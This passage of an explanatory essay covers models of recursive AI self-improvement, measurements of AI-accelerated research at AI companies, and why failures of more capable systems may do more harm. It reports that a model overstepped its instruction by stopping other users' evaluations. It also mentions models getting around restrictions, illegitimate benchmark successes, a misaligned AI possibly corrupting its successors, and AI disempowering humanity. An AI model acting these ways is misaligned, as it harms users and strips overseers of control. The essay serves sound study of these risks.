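The three columns look similar at time 1, but by time 4 A is about 19 in the first, 55 in the second and 3,125 in the third. When r is 1, growth is exponential, so every doubling takes the same time. When r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and when r is 1.2, each takes 13% less time. In that last case, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never adds up to more than 1, and A becomes infinite at time 5.

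Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. A finite number of chips with finite energy cannot do infinite work, so the curve has to bend into an S before time 5. The model can still be useful for the part before the bend. Exponential growth describes the first hours of a bacterial culture well, even though the bacteria would eventually outweigh the Earth if it continued. If the limit for AI lies a million times above the starting point, the model could be accurate for most of the rise. Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows where the limits would start to matter, because AI has only just begun to automate AI research.

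### More researchers or better ones

Because A measures efficiency, the model describes a growing number of AI researchers whose ability stays the same. Ord calls this a labour explosion and notes that an intelligence explosion still lacks a proper model. He regards the labour explosion as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would if that helped more.

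*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that more researchers cannot always make up for less ability. The standard model implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much research it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. More copies help only with the tasks that AI can already do. If the first automated researchers lack an ability that the best human researchers have, Ord's lower bound could be too high.

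Only so many researchers can also work usefully at the same time. Standard models assume that doubling their number always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand or a billion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because researchers have to divide the work into separate useful tasks and then combine the results. In the equation, λ would fall as the number of copies grows. The article still concludes that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, perhaps later than the standard models predict.

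### The time it takes to go round

The equation also leaves out the time a developer needs to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute. It treats improvement as continuous, with every small gain immediately speeding up the search for the next one. Ord calls the time for one full cycle of improvement the generation time, and he shows that it matters far more than the standard model suggests.

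He proves that if improvement comes in steps, A reaches infinity in a finite time only under two conditions. The gains must add up without limit, and the generation times must shrink toward zero fast enough that their sum stays finite. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example that meets both. In it, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

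Even enormous gains per generation cannot produce infinite ability in a finite time unless generation times shrink. If each generation took a year and squared the ability of its predecessor, growth would be far faster than exponential, but ability would still be finite after ten years because there would have been only ten generations. Generation times must also shrink quickly enough. If the generations take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total time still grows without limit, so only a finite number of them can occur before any given date.

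Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some parts of the loop are very quick, such as redesigning a model's scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. But a model that keeps rewriting its scaffold remains the same model and would probably soon run out of improvements. Improving the initial training method takes months. Replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique used to print the most advanced chips, could take decades.

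A minimum generation time prevents A from becoming infinite in a finite time, but growth could still be extremely fast. If each generation took at least a month and doubled A, A could grow 4,096-fold in a year. Ord considers it plausible that progress would be exponential at first, at the pace of human research, and then faster than exponential as AI takes over and the generation time falls. Once the generation time cannot fall any further, growth would be exponential again, at a much higher rate, until it runs into other limits and levels off.

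This makes early measurements hard to interpret. In the standard model, a growth rate that rises from 10% to 20% to 30% a month suggests that A is heading for infinity. Ord shows that A would never reach infinity even if this pattern continued forever. Because the outcome depends on the whole future course of the loop, a few years of data cannot prove that an explosion is under way or rule one out.

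*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that the length of the development cycle limits how fast the loop can amplify progress. It uses the ratio of the feedback's strength to the rate at which research gets harder. If this ratio is below 1, the effects of an improvement fade from one cycle to the next. The ratio can be below 1 for every developer but above 1 for the field as a whole, because developers also learn from one another's advances. If this analysis is right, looking at each developer separately could miss an acceleration.

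### Estimates of r

Several published estimates use the letter r for a slightly different number, which is how many times the technology doubles when total research effort doubles. In Jones's model, it equals λ divided by β. This ratio passes 1 at the same point as Ord's exponent, but otherwise the two differ. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill collect estimates of the ratio from several fields.

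| Technology | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | About 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Problem solvers | 3.5 |
| AI software, Davidson and Houlden | 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 |
| AI software, Eth and Davidson | 0.5 to 2 |
| Chip technology | About 4 |

The estimates for individual fields measure only efficiency gains, meaning the same results with less computation. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) also counts new abilities, which raises its estimate, and allows for the limited computing power available for experiments, which lowers it. The range in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) also allows for the limit on experiments.

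Both ranges for AI software run from well below 1 to well above it. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) made their own estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models and got a similar result. They consider a software explosion hard to rule out, but warn that the available measures of research effort and its results are very imperfect. Even a narrower range might not settle the question, because the ratio can change as the easiest improvements run out.

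Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate about a 50% chance that software alone could sustain accelerating progress. Their estimate rises to about 75% when they include better chips, and to about 90% when they also include automated chip factories. These are judgements from what they call a rough research note, and they leave out regulation and other human decisions that might slow progress. Davidson and Houlden think a software explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of progress into less than a year, but they give only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

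Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add connections between areas of research and an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Progress can then become explosive even if no single area could achieve this alone. In their simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of research elsewhere leads within six years to a singularity, where the model goes to infinity. Ord cites the paper as an example of the continuous approach, so his point about generation time applies to it. The six-year figure is more useful as an indication of when growth might become very fast than as a date for infinite growth. The simulation also doesn't measure how strong these loops are in reality. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists estimating the conditions for acceleration with economic feedback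 as remaining work.

### Do ideas get harder too quickly?

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from computer chips. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that sustaining this pace takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Chip density grew by much more than a factor of 18, so the increase in researchers is less of a problem for a loop that depends on research than it may seem. Doubling every two years for four decades makes 20 doublings, or an improvement of about a million times. An 18-fold increase in researchers is only a little over four doublings. Each doubling of the research workforce therefore went with nearly five doublings of chip density. This is close to the ratio of about 5 that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill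 cite for recent hardware research, before the adjustments that bring it down to 4.

Bloom's finding thus shows that β is above zero, which the growth model already assumes, but not that β is greater than λ. Chip research needed more and more people, and better chips did not produce more people. Better chips could, however, produce more AI researchers. Chip research also relied on increasingly expensive equipment and factories, so the number of researchers doesn't explain all of the progress. The outcome is also much closer for software than for chips, because software's estimated ratio is near 1 and a modest increase in difficulty could stop the acceleration.

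### Computing power for experiments

Testing an idea in AI research usually requires training a model. If a developer whose chips can run 100 large experiments a week replaced 1,000 human researchers with a million AI copies, it would have many more ideas to choose from but could still test at most 100 of them a week. The copies would also need chips to run on, which would leave fewer for experiments.

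Better researchers could get more out of each experiment. They might choose more promising ideas, notice bugs before a large run, or learn from small models what would happen in large ones. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size. How much this helps depends on whether results from small experiments carry over to the largest systems. If they don't, researchers need bigger experiments as the systems grow.

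Economists express the question as an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity between research labour and computing power is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress no matter how many researchers there are. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this elasticity in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

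Their two models gave opposite answers. The basic one, which uses the total computing power available for research, puts the elasticity above 1, so a software explosion remains possible. The other accounts for the rising expense of experiments near the frontier as the largest AI models grow. It puts the elasticity below 1, in which case a shortage of chips would prevent an explosion through software alone. Data from four companies over a decade is not enough to decide between the two models. The data also comes from a period in which both staff and computing power were growing, whereas a software explosion would multiply the researchers while the number of chips hardly changed.

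Researchers could get better evidence by giving similar teams different amounts of computing power and comparing their progress. The results for human teams might still not hold for AI systems that can spend far more thought on planning each test.

### Tasks left to people

Automating most of the research speeds it up much less than automating all of it. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and people still have to do 10 days of the work. If AI does the other 90 days' worth a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 days, about nine times faster than before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so the speedup can't exceed tenfold.

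If people still do 1% of the work, the limit on the speedup rises to a hundredfold. The last few tasks therefore matter more than the many that AI takes over first, and a developer could automate 90% of its research without coming close to an explosive speedup. Some of the remaining tasks may be hard to automate because nobody can define them well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says that models of the loop still need to include research taste and vision, roughly the ability to recognise which questions are worth pursuing.

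The limit isn't permanent, though, because AI can take over more of the work that people still do. People freed from writing code could also spend all their time on the tasks that AI can't do. If several of them can work on those tasks at once, 10 days of work might take only two. In a model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to further tasks fast enough.

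### Knowing what counts as an improvement

To improve AI, a system has to tell better changes from worse ones. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) review attempts to let language models improve themselves and find that most stop making progress quickly. In a method called Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, but the gains end after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct their mistakes and sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI agent that can rewrite its own code, makes more progress but relies on tests that people designed.

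Much of this evidence comes from older models that revised their own answers, which is different from a research programme that trains successors. But the problem gets worse above human level, where people may no longer know the right answers or be able to write harder questions. A developer could then select systems that are better only at impressing the judges.

The problem is smaller in subjects with clear answers, such as mathematics and programming. Researchers can also automatically measure how much computation a new training method needs to reach a given prediction error. The loop could therefore keep making AI cheaper and better at those subjects. But Ord notes that even unlimited effective compute might not make a system better than people in fields where nobody has a clear way to rate its work.

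Zhang and colleagues think there is a deeper obstacle. They propose that an AI system can keep improving itself independently only if it can form and use a sufficiently complete description of how it works. They draw an analogy with the self-reproducing machines that the mathematician John von Neumann studied in the 1940s. He argued that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler ones, while machines above it can build equally or more complex ones. Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current language models can form and use such a description of themselves.

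A model that edits itself directly may need to understand its own workings, but it is much less clear that a model needs such self-knowledge to design a new one. Human researchers have built steadily better AI systems without understanding their own brains, and with only a limited understanding of the systems. Copies of an AI could follow the same process of proposing changes, training models and testing the results. They would still need good tests, so evaluation is a more plausible limit on their progress than a lack of self-knowledge.

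### Thorstad's critique

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad challenges the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that such an unusual claim needs strong evidence and that its defenders have not provided it. Chalmers, for example, assumes that the ability to design intelligent systems grows in proportion to intelligence. Thorstad sees little reason to believe this would hold over many rounds of self-improvement, because good ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, and physical resources are limited. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often led to only linear gains in performance, as in chess.

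The growth models address part of this critique because they include the increasing difficulty of finding ideas as β, and progress can still accelerate if λ is larger than β. The argument from chess also depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means a player's expected score is about ten times the opponent's. Ord points out that a program whose rating rises in a straight line is improving exponentially when measured by its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale directly measures how much better an AI would become at research, which is what matters for the loop.

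Thorstad is more persuasive about the lack of evidence. Genewein and colleagues cite him in acknowledging that sustained hyperbolic growth, the kind that runs to infinity in the standard model, is a strong assumption. The estimates for software fall on both sides of the threshold, the two estimates of the compute bottleneck contradict each other, and nobody has observed a fully automated loop. This evidence is too weak to justify confidence that an explosion will happen or that it won't.

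The premise that progress may speed up also assumes much less than the hypothesis Thorstad attacks. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times faster and then never accelerates it again. Each year would then bring as much progress as a decade of research by people alone, even though there would be no explosion in the mathematical sense.

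## How much AI research AI does today, and what it has changed

By late 2026, AI companies and outside researchers had published measurements of a partly automated version of the loop. These cover the share of research that AI does, how much faster research goes as a result, and whether that speed-up leads to further speed-ups.

Even if AI does a large share of AI research, the research may not go much faster, because the work left to people limits the speed-up. If it does go faster, that may not lead to further speed-ups.

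### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI "collaborates" and can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" and completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

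The Chinese report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes how Anthropic produced these figures. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The result therefore depends on an AI system's judgement of work done by closely related systems. The increase may also exaggerate the change in daily practice, because a kind of task that moves from just below AL4 to just above it is added to the total in full, however small the move.

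Claude also wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's software in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Anthropic's finding that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also cites the company's comparison of research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. The comparison of decisions matters more for the loop than the amount of code, because choosing what to try is one of the tasks that could still slow research after AI has taken over the programming.

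In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI's researchers use AI heavily. The median researcher's daily spending on it rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a chart described by Willison (2026).

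However, spending and working hours measure effort, much of which may not speed anything up. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that AI agents at Anthropic worked more hours than people for the first time in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. But human attention had become a bottleneck. Agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for people to respond, and setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn.

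### How much faster research has become

Anthropic's employees report enormous gains. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, a document about the model's abilities and risks, they estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. In informal polls in October 2026, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model put the figure at about 12, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

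METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, considers those polls very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain is not the same as a company's (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its sample size and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises the fourfold figure and offers a low-confidence guess that AI made the staff's work about 1.55 times as fast, or about 1.75 times for research engineering.

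Even if employees did work four times as fast, Anthropic's models would not improve four times as fast, because research also depends on computing power for experiments. Measuring the pace of progress directly is therefore better. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of that pace due to AI. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card's estimate was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

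The most thorough outside measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's data on benchmark scores, training computation and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress in one. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

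METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If so, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR's results are therefore closer to those in the Opus 5.5 card than the headline of a doubling suggests. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, still found them serious. Based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety policy, she thinks Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

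The estimated speed-up of 1.9 times varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so they may overstate progress on messier work. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make normal growth afterwards look like acceleration.

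Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the redactions in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argues the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, but accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He promises that Anthropic will publish its own analysis.

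Scores can start rising faster without AI being the cause. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. People could have developed this new method without help from AI. Reasoning models appeared before October 2025, so their invention cannot explain all of the later acceleration at Anthropic, but another change of method might explain part of it. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025.

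Some writers are more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Todd looked at several indicators earlier in the year in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. Both relied on public information. Zvi points out that someone looking only at released models can still argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, but that this argument fails once internal models are included. Naam and METR could both be right, since a model can improve quickly at benchmarks without improving at real research.

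### Tests outside the companies

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16.

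Time horizons no longer work well as a measure of the strongest models. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that METR has too few long tasks because they are increasingly expensive to build and validate. The 12-hour estimate had a range of 5 to 61 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. When METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it also judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. It considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A score of "at least 16 hours" could mean 20 hours or 200, so time horizons cannot currently confirm or rule out the acceleration at Anthropic.

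Even an accurate horizon would be a poor measure of reliability. In early 2026, the best public models had a horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only about 1.5 hours at 80%. An AI that fails half of its day-long research tasks can still be useful if people can easily spot the failures, but much of the benefit disappears if checking takes nearly as long as doing the work.

METR has also tried AI on a real research problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which participants compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Participants had already made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. METR estimates that each further 1% speedup takes a person about 16 hours, at a cost of roughly $2,500. It had six AI models start from the March 2026 record, with a budget of up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. The test is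 hard because people had already found the easy improvements, but the difficulty is realistic because AI companies have also spent years working on their own training methods.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) looked at whole research projects instead of single improvements. The team had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 investigate the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may be harsh when they judge other answers to their own questions. Still, the results suggest that AI can do much of the practical work of a project without producing research that experts accept.

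The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The system did so from that single instruction, then tested various ways of improving the model, apparently with some success. The model was still poor, which is unsurprising given how little computing power the system had. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, takes this as evidence that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps, but he considers it unclear whether AI could create a significantly better successor on its own.

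### Whether the speed-up sustains itself

People who say recursive self-improvement has begun may mean very different things. METR (2026) notes that some use the term for any feedback from AI to its own development, while others require full autonomy or growth faster than exponential. By the broadest definition, it has been happening for years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* instead examines whether AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and computing power stopped growing.

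The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. It estimates that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both tripled each year, so it assumes that doubling the effort doubles the efficiency. Doubling the efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. The loop can sustain itself if those 4.5 points double research effort again, which requires each point to raise research effort by at least about 15%.

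To estimate the actual gain, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that AI barely raised engineers' productivity at the start of this period but had quadrupled it by the end. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop was not strong enough to sustain itself. The paper considers the fourfold figure very likely too high. Redwood Research's guess of 1.55 would imply only about 3% per point.

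The 15% threshold is uncertain too. One estimate cited in the paper is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, not three. That would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the staff's fourfold figure would then be enough. The threshold would be higher if research effort is growing faster than the paper assumes. This is quite possible, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Two of the paper's co-authors call its calibration "very loose" in METR's note.

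The gain per point is probably also rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over 16 points may understate the gain from the latest points. The paper therefore does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

METR's later finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled doesn't show that this point has arrived. The pace could double once and then stay there, and Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout. The researchers saw no major shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But they changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment, and say they are not confident in this conclusion.

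An acceleration could also start and then run out. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computation for that step, training would become only twice as efficient, and further progress would depend on the other step. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the harvest goes quickly at first and then slows down. The small gains in the NanoGPT speedrun are what this model would predict when people have already made the easy improvements.

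An acceleration that began only in easy-to-check tasks could spread to others. For example, a system good only at such tasks could discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in every other field.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

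They disagreed more about the route to automated AI research. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path through steady improvement, while several academics saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Each group suspected the other of bias. Some company researchers thought academics were out of touch with the latest systems, and some sceptics pointed out that companies have to impress investors. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder to automate. The results of Kirgis and colleagues fit that expectation.

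The sample is not representative, because the team invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. The answers also predate the models of 2026. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research in-house, and only a fifth expected a public release. The in-house prediction already looks good, because a year later the evidence for acceleration at Anthropic came largely from models that the public could not use.

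Forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Among superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events, the median was 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast could be consistent with those in the study, because a system might be able to build its successor without tripling the growth rate of effective compute, for example if chips for experiments were scarce.

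Short-term forecasts are easier to check. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that range, although the lowest result from its alternative methods is not. Zvi says a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes the remaining human tasks will be about as easy to automate as earlier ones, but METR found that AI still cannot independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

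## Why failures of more capable systems could do more harm

Faster progress is a safety problem only if more capable systems can do more harm. They can do more harm in total even though they usually make fewer mistakes, because the harm also depends on how much work people give them, how well people check them, and what they can damage when they fail.

### Four factors

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, splits the risk into two parts: how likely the model is to attempt a harmful action, and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite the company's safeguards. A fuller breakdown has four factors:

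expected harm = number of tasks × failure rate × share of failures that go uncorrected × damage per uncorrected failure

A failure can be anything the developer didn't want the system to do, including helping a criminal, so the formula applies to misuse as well as misalignment.

More capable systems take on more tasks, because people give more work to a system that does it well and falling costs let them run more copies.

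Failure rates often fall as AI systems become more capable. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 took far fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. Anthropic also reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, although a Claude model did the judging. Misaligned behaviour may not follow the same trend. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that as AI takes over AI research, misalignment will either grow or shrink, because it is very unlikely to stay exactly the same. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink, but says this remains to be seen.

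More capable AI could raise or lower the share of failures that go uncorrected. It can help with checking. Anthropic estimates that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. But people check less when a system is usually right, and they can't read code as fast as AI can write it. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview's skill at programming and computer security also makes it better at getting around restrictions.

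Failures of more capable systems tend to do more damage because people give these systems more access and more important work. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes a researcher who asked an early version of the model to stop one evaluation that no longer produced useful results. The model stopped every similar evaluation, including those of other users, despite specific warnings to be careful. If it could only have suggested a command, the researcher would have had a chance to notice the mistake. The harm also depends on how many fields a system works in. A chess program that fails loses a game. Brookings notes that the failures of narrow systems stay within their fields, while those of a general system may not.

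### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the factors combine.

| | Earlier system | Successor | Successor with better safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Failures | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share uncorrected | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Uncorrected failures | 100 | 200 | 10 |
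| Damage per uncorrected failure | 1 unit | 10 units | 5 units |
| Total harm | 100 units | 2,000 units | 50 units |

The successor is 100 times more reliable than the earlier system but does 20 times the harm. It does 100 times as many tasks, so the number of failures stays the same, but twice as many go uncorrected, and each of those does ten times the damage. For greater reliability alone to bring the harm back down to the earlier system's level, the successor would have to fail at only 1 in 2 million tasks.

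In the last column, total harm is half that of the earlier system. Compared with the plain successor, the system fails one-fifth as often, people miss one-quarter as large a share of its failures, and tighter access limits halve the damage from each missed failure. Together, these changes cut total harm by a factor of 40.

Even the plain successor does only a fifth as much harm per task as the earlier system. A user would be right to consider it safer for a given job, although it would do more total damage to society. The calculation leaves out the benefits of the 99 million extra tasks and the mistakes people would have made doing those tasks themselves.

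An average also doesn't show whether damage is spread evenly or comes from a single disaster. The successor's 200 uncorrected failures might each do 10 units of damage, or 199 might do none and one might do 2,000. The total is the same, but in the second case, months of harmless failures would give no warning of the disastrous one.

In the system card for Mythos Preview, quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, Anthropic says the model is the best-aligned it has released by a significant margin, but also likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it has released. In a passage quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic compares the model to a mountain guide. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, presumably because clients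 will follow the expert up harder mountains.

Anthropic judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". Outsiders can't check this by filling in the four factors, because Anthropic didn't calculate it. The company also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not consider these errors a significant danger with this model, but wrote that the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable models.

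### Less time to correct failures

Suppose people need six months to find, understand and fix a new kind of failure. If developers release a stronger generation of systems every two years, the fix will be ready long before the next generation. If they release one every three months, two stronger generations will have arrived by the time the fix is ready, and it may not work on either.

Ord expects recursive self-improvement to speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. AI capabilities could advance faster than safety research, a company's own deliberations, and society's ability to understand and respond. Larger jumps between releases would also remove the chance to learn from harm done by systems of intermediate strength. If an AI with the wrong goals helped build its successors, it might deliberately corrupt all of them before anyone noticed.

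Larger jumps in capability already make past experience less useful. Anthropic had relied partly on the good record of its earlier models as evidence that the next one would be safe. It gave that argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the capability gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gaps between previous releases.

AI can speed up the discovery of software flaws without speeding up the repairs. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, which gives Anthropic's partners access to the model Mythos Preview to test their own software, the model found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the bottleneck has already moved from finding flaws to fixing them. Until owners of the affected systems install the fixes, anyone else who finds the same flaws can exploit them.

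AI can also speed up the repairs. Barak expects AI agents to install updates and watch for intruders at small organisations that can't afford security staff. The time society loses therefore depends on how much of the defensive work AI can do. A fix may take minutes to write, but a hospital may need weeks to test it on equipment it can't switch off.

### Harm that people cannot undo

After a recoverable disaster, people can rebuild and change the practices that led to it. For example, a company can restore deleted files from a backup. Even a catastrophe that kills many people is recoverable in this sense if society survives and can prevent a repeat, although nothing can make up for the deaths. Human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI would be irreversible.

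In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they think humanity could probably survive the economic upheaval, wars, cyberattacks, biological weapons and oppression that AI might bring as an increasingly powerful tool. They consider AI systems that can permanently disempower humanity a greater danger. Such systems might kill everyone to stop people from building rival systems, or as a side effect of pursuing other goals.

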